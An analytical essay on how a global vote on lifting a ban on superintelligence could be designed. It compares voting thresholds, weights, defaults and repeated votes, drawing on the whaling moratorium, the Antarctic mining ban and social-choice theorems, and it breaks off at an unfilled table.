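# Decision rules and voting weights for a global verdict on superintelligence

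## What would be decided, and the parts of a decision rule

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some scientists and lawmakers want to prohibit it. A global verdict would be a collective yes or no by the world's governments or peoples on whether anyone may build it. Before the vote, someone has to decide who votes, how much each vote counts, how many yes votes are enough and what happens if there are too few. Together these choices form a decision rule, and two different rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same votes.

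### Superintelligence and the tool-only period

Sources define superintelligence differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a US bill by Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives the test as superiority to humans in most domains. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, defines it much more narrowly, as fully autonomous systems vastly more capable than people and able to overpower a country's security institutions. An AI that did most office work about as well as a good professional would be illegal under the summary's wording but would fall well short of Miotti's description. A definition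 that requires substantial superiority at every cognitive task is closer to Miotti's. The wording on the ballot matters because a no vote would forbid far more under the summary's definition than under Miotti's.

During a tool-only period, the law prohibits superintelligence and permits narrow and tool-like AI. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, draws the line between tools that people use and agents that pursue their own objectives outside human control. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the think tank Future of Life Institute, wants controllable tools for science and medicine to go ahead while work on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve AI systems) stops. On either view, a program that searches for drug molecules would stay legal, but a project to train an autonomous system better than humans at everything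 would not. General-purpose assistants that write software and act for hours unsupervised are harder to classify. Sanders and Casar treat such systems separately. Their ban on superintelligence is permanent, while their pause on other advanced AI lasts only until a new federal regulator has rules and review procedures in place. Until then, their regime is stricter than a tool-only period.

Such a period may also be enforceable only for a limited time. Miotti argues that governments can monitor a prohibition today because nearly all advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, the machines that make them come from one Dutch company, and the data centres are visible in satellite images. He expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make monitoring harder, possibly within a few years. As a campaigner he has reason to stress urgency, but the point also counts against his own proposal,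 since a vote on ending a prohibition means little once nobody can enforce the prohibition.

One reason to make the end of the period a collective decision is that superintelligence, if it could kill everyone, as Miotti and many AI scientists fear, endangers people even in countries with no AI industry. Another is that restraint by one country achieves little if a second goes ahead. These reasons support coordination but not yet a world vote, since an agreement among the few states that control chips and data centres might be enough. The case for counting everybody rests on legitimacy. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders says that Americans "and people throughout the world must determine that future", and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, makes strong public buy-in a condition for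 lifting a prohibition. The United States, the leading AI power, rejects the idea. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the American representative told the UN Security Council in September that his government opposed global governance of AI and the shifting of responsibility to international organisations, and President Trump said that the United States was far ahead and meant to stay there.

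### Treaty calls and bills in 2026

U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced on 25 March, would halt construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act followed in September. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

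In June, Miotti called for a treaty under which each party would prevent the development of superintelligence on its own territory, and the parties would respond to attempts by outsiders with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He says more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers belong to a coalition that wants binding limits, up to and including a ban. Aguirre reports that in September a group of 22 states led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI, and that Trump told the General Assembly he rejected any international scheme to govern it. CNews reports that China argued in the Security Council for restrictions and close cooperation.

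Talks on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons did little better. In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, gave themselves until 2028 to work out an accord. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, although seven countries had proposed to start negotiating some.

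None of this is a procedure for reaching a verdict. Miotti describes how states would monitor and enforce a prohibition but does not say who could end it. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill is nominally permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it like any other statute, so the verdict would be American rather than global. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, and others have drafted agreements, but there is no sign that governments have agreed on how to make such a decision together.

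### One question for every rule

Negotiators would have options besides yes and no. They could reserve superintelligence for a joint international project, tie permission to a safety test, or extend the prohibition for ten years and then reconsider. But with three or more options, the order in which an assembly votes on them can determine the winner, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the threshold or the weights. So it helps to compare the rules on a single yes-or-no proposal to end a tool-only period that is already in force. If the proposal passes, developers may build superintelligence; otherwise the prohibition continues.

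The simplification gives a voter who would accept superintelligence under strict conditions no way to say so, but it makes the possible errors easy to name. Mistaken approval means allowing superintelligence when nobody should build it, and mistaken refusal means forbidding it when somebody should. With the same voters and the same prohibition in force, any change that makes a yes harder to reach lowers the risk of mistaken approval and raises the risk of mistaken refusal. An assembly can reconsider a refusal later, though it will have missed any benefits in the meantime, but it cannot reconsider an approval if the warnings about loss of control are right.

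### The parts of a rule

Any decision rule must first specify who votes. The UN General Assembly has 193 member states, the weapons convention 128 and the Security Council 15, so "the world's governments" could mean several different groups. Citizens could also vote in a referendum, and their answer may differ from that of their governments. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a literature review, lists membership first among the design choices, including whether a body is regional or universal and whether it admits members other than states.

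The next part is voting weight, the number or share of votes a participant holds. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes mostly follow a formula that measures the size of a member's economy, with about 5% of the total set aside as basic votes. In ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10%. Weight could also depend on population or on affected interest, which is what a person or group stands to gain or lose from the decision.

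Weight is easy to confuse with voting power, which is how often a participant's vote changes the result. Suppose three voters hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two of them can pass it and none can pass it alone, so the voter with 2 votes has as much power as the others. If two votes move from the second voter to the first, the holdings become 51, 47 and 2, and the first voter alone decides every proposal.

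The threshold is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. A simple majority means more yes votes than no votes. Unanimity requires every voter to vote yes, and a supermajority is any threshold between the two, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. Under consensus, a proposal passes without a vote if nobody formally objects. The table assumes that ten voters have one vote each and all take part. Its right-hand column shows the blocking minority, which is the smallest group that can keep a proposal from reaching its threshold.

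| Rule | Yes votes that suffice | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 7 | 4 |
| Three-quarters | 8 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 10 | 1 |
| Consensus | no vote takes place | 1 objector |

Unanimity and consensus look alike in the table, but they differ when members are reluctant. If four of the ten favour a proposal and six mildly dislike it but keep quiet, it passes by consensus but fails under strict unanimity, where a single abstention is enough to block it. One determined opponent can block a proposal under either rule. The weapons talks ran on consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty and did not get one.

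A double majority rule requires a proposal to pass two separate thresholds. For example, ordinary decisions of the Council of the European Union need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

A percentage also needs a base, the total it is a share of. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft on AI governance, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* gives the count as 79 in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions. The 79 votes are 58% of the 136 cast for or against, 44% of the 178 that include abstentions, and 41% of all 193 members. These percentages are own calculations from that count and assume one vote per member. A majority of all members would take 97 votes, 18 more than the draft received. The draft passed, so the committee evidently did not count abstentions against it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves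 AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) puts the abstentions at 47, which would lower the 44% to 43% and leave the other two percentages unchanged.

The choice of base thus determines the effect of an abstention. If the base is votes cast, a state that abstains leaves the decision to others, but if it is the full membership, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no. Counting only votes cast can also let a small group decide. Forethought cites a 1980 article by Zamora, who found that most organisations required half the members to be present and then a simple majority of the votes cast. On one reading of that rule, a body of 193 could meet with 97 members and pass a proposal by 49 votes to 48, with a quarter of the membership in favour (own calculation, assuming that everyone present votes). This hardly matters for routine business, but for a verdict on superintelligence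 the choice of base could be as contentious as the threshold.

A decision rule can also include a veto, the power of one voter to stop a decision that otherwise has enough support. A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it. A veto can also exist without being written into the rules. The IMF requires 85% of the votes to change its quotas, and the United States alone holds enough to prevent a change. Some countries might claim special standing on AI, meaning a seat, voting weight or veto they hold because they develop AI or control what AI development needs.

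The last part is the default, the state of affairs that continues when no proposal reaches the threshold. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and gets 58%. Superintelligence stays illegal if the proposal was to lift a prohibition, but with the same support it stays legal, and developers carry on, if the proposal was to introduce one.

### What existing organisations chose

Founders of international organisations have had to choose among these parts many times. According to Forethought, roughly 45% of the organisations in the period after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Forethought calls its review a rough research note, drawing in part on conversations with language models, and it gives the number of organisations as 266 in one place and about 300 in another. Many organisations also use different rules for different bodies and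 subjects, so assigning each one to a single category is a simplification.

The larger number refers to a dataset by the political scientists Blake and Payton, covering organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought reports that they found smaller organisations and those concerned with security more likely to choose unanimity, and that the founding members' level of democracy made no significant difference. Drawing on other literature, Forethought adds that majority voting prevails in most UN agencies, international courts and human rights bodies, while weighted voting prevails in development banks and in organisations that regulate trade in a commodity. Within a single organisation, the strictest rules tend to apply to money, security and changes to the founding treaty.

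Forethought, citing the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, also describes a trade-off that helps to explain these choices. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and harder to reach, but it protects members from decisions that harm them. States give up that protection more readily when little is at stake. Nineteenth-century technical unions could move to majority voting because their powers were narrow and technical experts often ran them.

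A verdict on superintelligence fits none of these groups neatly. It concerns security, which points to unanimity, but its membership would be worldwide, which makes unanimity less likely on Blake and Payton's finding about size. It would also need the cooperation of a few powerful states, which tend to prefer weighted votes. The figures describe standing organisations that take many decisions, where a member that loses one vote can hope to win the next. An approval of superintelligence might leave no next vote, so states could reasonably demand more protection than they accept in a development bank. The dataset also omits organisations that were never formed because their founders could not agree on a voting rule, so the 45% for majority voting is weak evidence of how often states would accept that rule for a decision of this kind.

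## What happens when a vote fails, and how a ban is lifted

A two-thirds threshold can favour building superintelligence or favour waiting, depending on which side has to reach it. Suppose 60% of voters are against building it, 40% are for it, and nobody abstains. If superintelligence is legal when they vote, its opponents have to propose a ban, which fails with 60% of the vote, and developers carry on. If a ban is already in force, supporters of building have to propose lifting it, which fails with 40%, and the ban stays.

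A simple majority would avoid this, because 60% opposition is enough both to impose a ban and to keep one. The higher the threshold, the more often the default determines the outcome. With a two-thirds threshold, this happens whenever opposition to building is between one-third and two-thirds of the vote. With a three-quarters threshold, the range is one-quarter to three-quarters (own calculation, assuming no abstentions).

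Something similar happened at the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in September 2018. The IWC has had a moratorium on commercial whaling since the 1980s and needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change its binding rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) reports that members voted 39 to 25 for a new whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. Later that week they voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese package that would have let commercial whaling resume. About 60% of those voting sided with protecting whales both times (own calculation, excluding abstentions). The moratorium stayed in place, but the sanctuary failed because it fell short of three-quarters. Japan's package would have failed under a simple majority too, so the threshold changed only the sanctuary result. Before the moratorium, the same rule protected whalers.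 In 1980, a ban on hunting sperm whales failed even though 70% voted for it (14 to 6), according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*.

Building superintelligence is legal by default today. A treaty of the kind Miotti proposes would ban it only in the countries that join. Each country would choose for itself whether to join, but lifting the ban would require a joint decision by the members.

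### Repeated votes

Supporters of lifting a ban can propose it again after a failed vote. They need to win only once if that win leads to a system that nobody can switch off or a design that nobody can make secret again. If each vote independently has a 5% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval is about 64% after 20 votes (1 − 0.95^20) and 92% after 50 (own calculations).

The total depends heavily on the assumption that the votes are independent. If the same governments vote for the same reasons every time, it can stay close to 5% however many votes take place. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real assembly. The South Atlantic sanctuary is a real example of a recurring proposal. The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* reports that members have considered it at almost every meeting since 1999 and have never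 passed it. Its support has changed, though. In 2024 it got 40 votes to 14, or 74%, and would have passed if a single opponent had abstained (own calculation). In October 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, it missed by four votes, and Greenpeace pointed out that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, were absent. Most votes in such a body are predictable from one meeting to the next, but attendance and a few changes of government can settle a close result.

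A late approval may also be right. If researchers learn in the meantime how to build superintelligence safely, a rule that prevented a yes at the fifteenth vote could cause a mistaken refusal. The 64% measures a danger only if the case against building is as strong as before and the approval comes from something like a poorly attended meeting.

The assembly could also restore the ban after lifting it, since building the system might take months or years. But building would stay legal unless the assembly voted again, and if restoring the ban also took two-thirds, a little over a third of the voters could block it. A cautious rule would therefore let a simple majority, or even a minority, suspend an approval at any time before the first system exists.

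The problem is only partly reversed if building superintelligence is legal by default. Opponents can then propose a ban every year and may eventually win, but a later vote can lift the ban, and it comes too late if developers finish first. Only the opponents face a deadline, and they don't know when it is.

### Intervals, second votes and expiry dates

Negotiators could limit how often the question comes up, or require more than one approval. The table shows our calculations of the chance that superintelligence is allowed at least once over 20 years. We assume that votes are independent and that the chance per vote stays the same however often votes are held. The last row includes confirming votes held after the 20 years.

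| Votes over 20 years | 5% chance per vote | 1% chance per vote |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 64% | 18% |
| One every two years | 40% | 10% |
| One every five years | 19% | 4% |
| One a year, and a second vote has to confirm any approval | 5% | 0.2% |

A minimum interval between votes is simple, but it protects mistaken refusals as well as correct ones. If a safe method turned up a year after a vote, a five-year interval would delay its benefits by four years, even if everyone now agreed to lift the ban. The figures probably also overstate how well this remedy works, since rarer votes attract more lobbying, which may raise the chance of approval at each one.

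Requiring two approvals several years apart works better, because it filters out short-lived majorities but not lasting ones. A proposal with a 90% chance at each vote passes both 81% of the time, while one with a 5% chance passes both once in 400 attempts (own calculation, again assuming independent votes). This works only if the ban stays fully in force between the two votes. Otherwise companies would raise money and build data centres because of the first approval, and governments would have to decide at the second vote whether to write off that investment.

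An expiry date makes voters reconsider a ban, but it also makes superintelligence legal by default if a renewal vote fails. If a ban lapses after ten years unless two-thirds vote to renew it, superintelligence becomes legal even when 60% of voters oppose building it. If each renewal has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one lapse in 20 renewals is 64%. Renewal by simple majority would remove much of the danger, since 60% would then be enough. Negotiators could also make the ban permanent and put the expiry date on any approval to build, but this would help only until someone finished building superintelligence.

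The IWC has some experience with expiry, but only of permissions, not bans. Its limits for hunting by indigenous communities ran for a few years at a time, and renewing them took three-quarters of the votes. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members approved limits for several hunts in 2012 but did not approve Greenland's until 2014. In 2018 they voted 58 to 7 for a seven-year extension, followed by limited automatic renewal every six years. The countries that proposed automatic renewal tied it to scientific advice that circumstances had not changed significantly and that the hunt would not harm the stock. Chile objected to making renewal automatic, and several conservation groups complained that it weakened members' scrutiny.

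A superintelligence ban could work in a similar way. It would stay in force, and members would vote on it only after a scientific body reported a relevant change. That would reduce the number of votes without fixing an interval between them, but whoever appointed the scientists would gain a good deal of control over the agenda.

### Binding a later generation

Each of these devices has a democratic drawback because it makes a ban harder to lift. If governments adopt a ban in 2030, 60% of voters in 2060 could want superintelligence and still be unable to have it. Those voters would not have chosen the ban or the threshold for lifting it, and some might be dying of diseases they expect superintelligence to cure.

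The usual reply is that an approval binds later generations more tightly than a refusal does. People born after a refusal can still approve superintelligence with a large majority, but people born after it exists may be unable to reject it. The ban of 2060 would also rest on the 40% of living voters who still supported it, not only on the votes of people who had since died.

This reply is persuasive to anyone who believes superintelligence would be impossible to undo. Someone who expects superintelligence to stay under human control has little reason to accept the reply, since an approval would then be as open to revision as a refusal. The reply also leaves out that a refusal is permanent for those who die waiting, and that the living 40% can prevail only because an earlier generation set the threshold. Two design choices weaken the objection while keeping the ban. The founders can hold themselves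 to the threshold they set for their successors, as the IWC does with its three-quarters rule, or they can let the threshold fall over time, as the Antarctic mining ban does at one stage of its procedure.

### The 2025 Statement as a rule for lifting a ban

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence outlines a decision rule, though it is not a legal text. Its full wording, in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not end before there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

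Under this rule, the ban stays in place by default and can't be lifted unless both conditions are met. The phrase "not before" leaves open whether the ban must then end or whether governments could still refuse to lift it. The rule sets no threshold for either condition and names no one to judge whether it has been met.

"Broad scientific consensus" could mean a survey of researchers, a joint finding by national academies, or a report by an international panel. The choice of experts would matter a great deal, since many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build it. The experts would also need an agreed question. The Statement requires that development *will* be safe, which is a prediction about how particular developers will behave as well as about the technology. Nine in ten scientists might call a project safe while each putting the risk of catastrophe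 at 2%, and whether that meets the condition depends on what risk counts as safe. A better question would name a specific project and a maximum probability of catastrophe.

Although public buy-in is easier to measure, it is no easier to define. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement, against 5% for the status quo. If those respondents were the voters, a proposal to impose the ban would narrowly miss a two-thirds threshold (own comparison). Some of the 64% would presumably switch sides once scientists were satisfied, so the figure measures support for waiting, not permanent opposition. It also leaves open how each country's public should count, since a large worldwide majority could include large countries where most people were against. In *The perpetual technological cage*,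 one signatory says they signed because superintelligence without a global consensus would spread the risks to everyone but not the benefits. Taken literally, consensus would give every objector a veto, which is much more than "strong public buy-in" requires, so signatories evidently had different rules in mind.

If the assembly that votes on lifting the ban also certifies that the conditions for lifting it are met, those conditions add little, because a government that wants to vote yes will find them met. If an independent panel must certify the science first, the panel gains a veto, and governments will fight over its membership. Using a panel still fits the Statement better, because it separates the judgement about safety from the judgement about whether people want superintelligence.

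### The Antarctic mining ban

The states that jointly govern Antarctica adopted the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining there, in 1991. Article 25, reproduced in Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, sets out how the ban can be lifted. The states with a vote on Antarctic affairs, known as consultative parties, can change the protocol at any time, but until 2048 lifting the ban requires all of them to agree. According to Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, the ban has no expiry date, although many people think it ends in 2048, and a review will take place only if a consultative party requests one.

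A request after that date, fifty years after the protocol took effect, leads to a conference and a two-stage procedure. Adopting an amendment takes a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. This means 20 of those states have to agree and 7 can block (own calculation). The amendment then takes effect once three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all of the original 26. The threshold for adoption therefore falls after fifty years, but each original party can still prevent an amendment from taking effect. States that became consultative parties later count towards the three-quarters but have no such veto. A superintelligence treaty on this model would reward countries for joining early, but it would also give a permanent privilege to whichever countries joined first.

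Any proposal to lift the mining ban must also include binding rules on mining, with an agreed way to determine whether an activity is acceptable and on what conditions. A similar rule for superintelligence would fill the largest gap in the 2025 Statement, because governments would have to settle who certifies safety, and by what test, before the ban ended.

The protocol's weak point is its withdrawal clause. An earlier draft required all consultative parties to agree to any change, but the United States insisted on something looser. The clause in the final text applies only if an amendment has been adopted but has not taken effect within three years. Any party may then give notice and leave two years later. One original party's veto can therefore impose a delay of about five years on a country determined to mine.

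Nobody can hold such a conference before 2048, so we don't know how these rules will work under pressure. The fifty-year wait would suit superintelligence badly if Miotti is right that monitoring may become much harder within a few years. Allowing withdrawal would be worse still, because one country's superintelligence could endanger everybody, whereas a mine would damage only part of a continent.

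### The whaling moratorium

The whaling ban has faced opposition for forty years. Its legal basis is the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946), which gives each member one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, but changes to the Schedule, the binding list of catch limits and protected areas, need three-quarters. A member that objects to a change within 90 days is exempt from it. Any member can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January.

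The whaling moratorium passed in July 1982 by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to testimony at a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982) two months later. That was 78% of the votes cast, and two members changing from yes to no would have defeated it. Counting abstentions in the total would also have defeated it, since 25 is only 68% of the 37 members who voted or abstained (own calculations). According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, eight countries still had whaling industries, and all except Spain voted against the moratorium.

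The new paragraph, printed in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1982), set commercial catch limits at zero "until the Commission decides otherwise". Supporters of whaling, rather than its opponents, now had to find a three-quarters majority. Members were to complete a comprehensive assessment by 1990 and then consider other limits, but the paragraph did not provide for what would happen if they could not agree. The IWC's scientists worked out a method for setting safe catches, which the members endorsed in 1994 but never used. They wanted an inspection scheme first, and talks on that reached an impasse in 2007. Supporters of whaling could say that they had met the scientific condition and that their opponents had then stalled on the political one. Opponents could answer that parts of the science, such as the number of minke whales in the Antarctic, were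 still in dispute. The 2025 Statement could lead to the same kind of dispute because its two conditions are undefined.

In 2006, supporters of lifting the whaling ban won a vote of 33 to 32 for a resolution calling it "no longer necessary", as Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. The resolution had no legal effect. Lifting the ban required three-quarters of the votes, or 49 of the 65 cast (own calculation). By 2018 the supporters had lost their majority. Japan's package that year combined catch limits for healthy stocks with an amendment to the convention that would let a simple majority change the Schedule. India suggested two-thirds as a compromise. Several opponents defended the existing three-quarters rule, which also applied to the package itself.

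After the defeat, Japan's vice-minister for fisheries announced a fundamental reassessment of his country's position. Japan gave notice in December and left the IWC on 30 June 2019. According to *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), it planned to resume whaling in its own waters the next day. In *Whaling in Japan*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan blames members who cared only about protecting whales and would not take any step towards a common position. The ministry is defending its own decision, but more than thirty years of negotiation had indeed brought Japan no commercial quota.

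Other countries had avoided the ban by objecting to it, without leaving for good. The International Environmental Agreements Database Project's *Amendments To The Schedule* lists objections by Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru and Japan later withdrew theirs, but Norway's and Russia's still stand. Iceland left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with an objection it had not made the first time, and resumed whaling in 2006.

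Each departure also changes who votes. Japan no longer has a vote, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* noted in 2024, so lifting the ban from inside has become harder. That year, a resolution on commercial whaling passed by 37 to 12. At the latest meeting, in Hobart, a proposal for a path back to commercial whaling did not reach a vote, according to Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*.

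The moratorium has therefore survived every attempt to lift it, and Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales commercially. This is tolerable for whales because a few national hunts kill far fewer animals than the nearly 70,000 killed each year in the 1960s. A superintelligence ban could fail completely if one capable developer were exempt, so it could not include the right to object or a six-month exit. Yet those rights may be part of why whaling countries accepted majority decisions, and a treaty without them would be harder for AI-developing countries to sign.

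## Majority and supermajority thresholds

If no collective rule applies, the most optimistic developer capable of building superintelligence decides for everyone. Suppose nobody should build it, but ten companies or governments could, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40% (own calculation). Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each actor wants what is best for everyone, and errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But only the most optimistic estimate matters, and the more actors there are, the further above the truth it tends to be.

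If ten actors can each build superintelligence and there is no vote, the effective threshold is one in ten. Suppose superintelligence should not be built and each actor has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to build it. The chance that at least one does so is 40%. Under a majority vote, at least six would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is about three in a million. Unanimity creates the opposite risk. If superintelligence should be built and each actor has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 40% (own calculations, assuming independent errors). Bostrom and colleagues treat such a veto as a form of the unilateralist's curse, and they suggest a majority vote as one remedy.

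The 40% is too high if the actors' errors have a common cause. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety study, they will be wrong together, so the chance that someone goes ahead is closer to 5%, but a vote among them then gives hardly any protection either. An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can also correct for it alone, by asking what it would believe if the other nine had all decided against going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate of the project's value should be before it goes ahead, on a scale where zero is break-even and one is the standard deviation of an actor's error. The threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that people wrongly assume the curse affects all agents, however they reason. But companies competing for an enormous prize have strong reasons not to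 be this cautious.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, that people who acted without permission have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most of his peers with access to them would presumably have disapproved. But Thomas Austin released about a dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, and their descendants became the country's most hated pest. Even a good average record would be a poor guide to decisions about superintelligence, because it comes from a world that survived all of the failures.

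Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among those able to carry out the project. They point out that this may skew the result, because actors who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. Such a vote on superintelligence would leave out every country that had chosen not to compete. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a vote of everyone affected, but do not choose between the two.

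### Two arguments for a simple majority

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains them as follows:

- The rule produces a result for every possible combination of votes.
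- It treats all voters alike, so it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- It treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It responds to votes. A voter who switches to one option never makes that option lose, and breaks a tie in its favour.

A two-thirds threshold for lifting a ban fails the third condition, because the ban stays if 60 of 100 voters want superintelligence and also stays if all 100 switch sides, so that only 40 want it.

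So anyone who defends a supermajority has to explain why one option deserves an advantage. The theorem doesn't rule out a good explanation. Criminal courts favour acquittal because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this presumption of innocence as a case where favouring one option may be right. An assembly could in theory treat both options alike by requiring two-thirds for either, but then a closer vote would produce no decision. The legality of building superintelligence can't be left undecided in this way, because at any moment building it is either legal or illegal.

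The second argument is about how many people a decision overrules. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved a result of the political scientist Douglas Rae. Simple majority gives the best prospects to a voter who does not yet know which option they will prefer, is equally likely to prefer either, and loses the same amount whenever the result goes against them. It also minimises the number of people on the losing side. If 60 of 100 voters want to lift a ban, a simple majority overrules 40 of them, while a two-thirds threshold overrules 60.

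Both conditions may not hold for a vote on superintelligence. The governments that would negotiate the threshold already know roughly how they would vote, so they can choose one that produces the result they want. The stakes also differ, because an assembly can reconsider a refusal but may be unable to reverse an approval. The case for a supermajority therefore depends on how much more approval would harm those who oppose it than refusal would harm those who want approval.

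### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which threshold a person would choose before knowing what the group was going to decide. They weighed two costs. The first, which they called external cost, is the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against their will. It falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero under unanimity, when nobody can act without that person's consent. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. It rises with the threshold, steeply near unanimity, because every remaining voter can demand concessions for agreeing. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it need not be one-half.

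Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off between external costs and decision costs supports a lower threshold for imposing a ban on superintelligence than for lifting one. The external cost of wrongly lifting a ban could be as large as any possible cost, while the main decision cost is delay, meaning the benefits that people miss while diplomats negotiate. This favors a high threshold for lifting a ban. A high threshold is much less attractive for imposing a ban while building is legal, because developers continue during the negotiations and may finish.

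Bargaining can also make a supermajority much less reassuring than its size suggests. If a proposal to lift the ban is ten votes short, its supporters can offer the reluctant governments money, chips or a share in the project. Such deals may leave everyone better off in ordinary politics, but a government that changes its vote in return for one has learned nothing new about whether superintelligence is safe.

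### Deriving a threshold from the cost of mistakes

Buchanan and Tullock's argument does not produce a number. One way to get one is to treat each vote as evidence, as Condorcet did in his 1785 jury theorem. He assumed that voters judge independently and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 193 voters who are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right more than 99% of the time (own calculation).

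Simple majority is the most accurate rule under Condorcet's assumptions if both answers are equally likely before the vote. But accuracy is the right goal only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, worked out the best supermajority from the number of members, their ability, and how strongly the group should favour the status quo at the outset. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, use a more general model that specifies how bad each mistake is and lets members differ in ability.

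With voters of equal ability the derivation takes only a few steps. Let n be the number of voters, p the chance that each is right, and k the number of yes votes. If superintelligence should be built, the probability of a particular set of k yes votes and n − k no votes is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). If it should not be built, the probability of the same votes is (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k). Dividing the first by the second gives

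(p/(1 − p))^(2k − n).

Each vote by which yes leads no multiplies the odds that superintelligence should be built by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a voter is right. If voters are right 60% of the time, this factor is 1.5.

Before the vote, mistaken approval has an expected loss, which is the probability that superintelligence should not be built times the harm of building it anyway. Mistaken refusal has an expected loss too. Let R be the first divided by the second. Approval makes sense when the votes have multiplied the odds by more than R. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the threshold:

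yes votes > n/2 + ln(R) / (2 ln(p/(1 − p))).

If R is 1, the second term vanishes and a simple majority is enough. An R of 1,000 could mean that both answers seem equally likely beforehand and a mistaken approval is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection, or that the danger seems only 10% likely and a mistaken approval is 9,000 times as harmful. The table shows the yes votes needed for several values of R, with 193 voters and with 20 (own calculations, assuming equal accuracy, independent judgements and no abstentions).

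| Accuracy of each voter | R | Of 193 voters | Of 20 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
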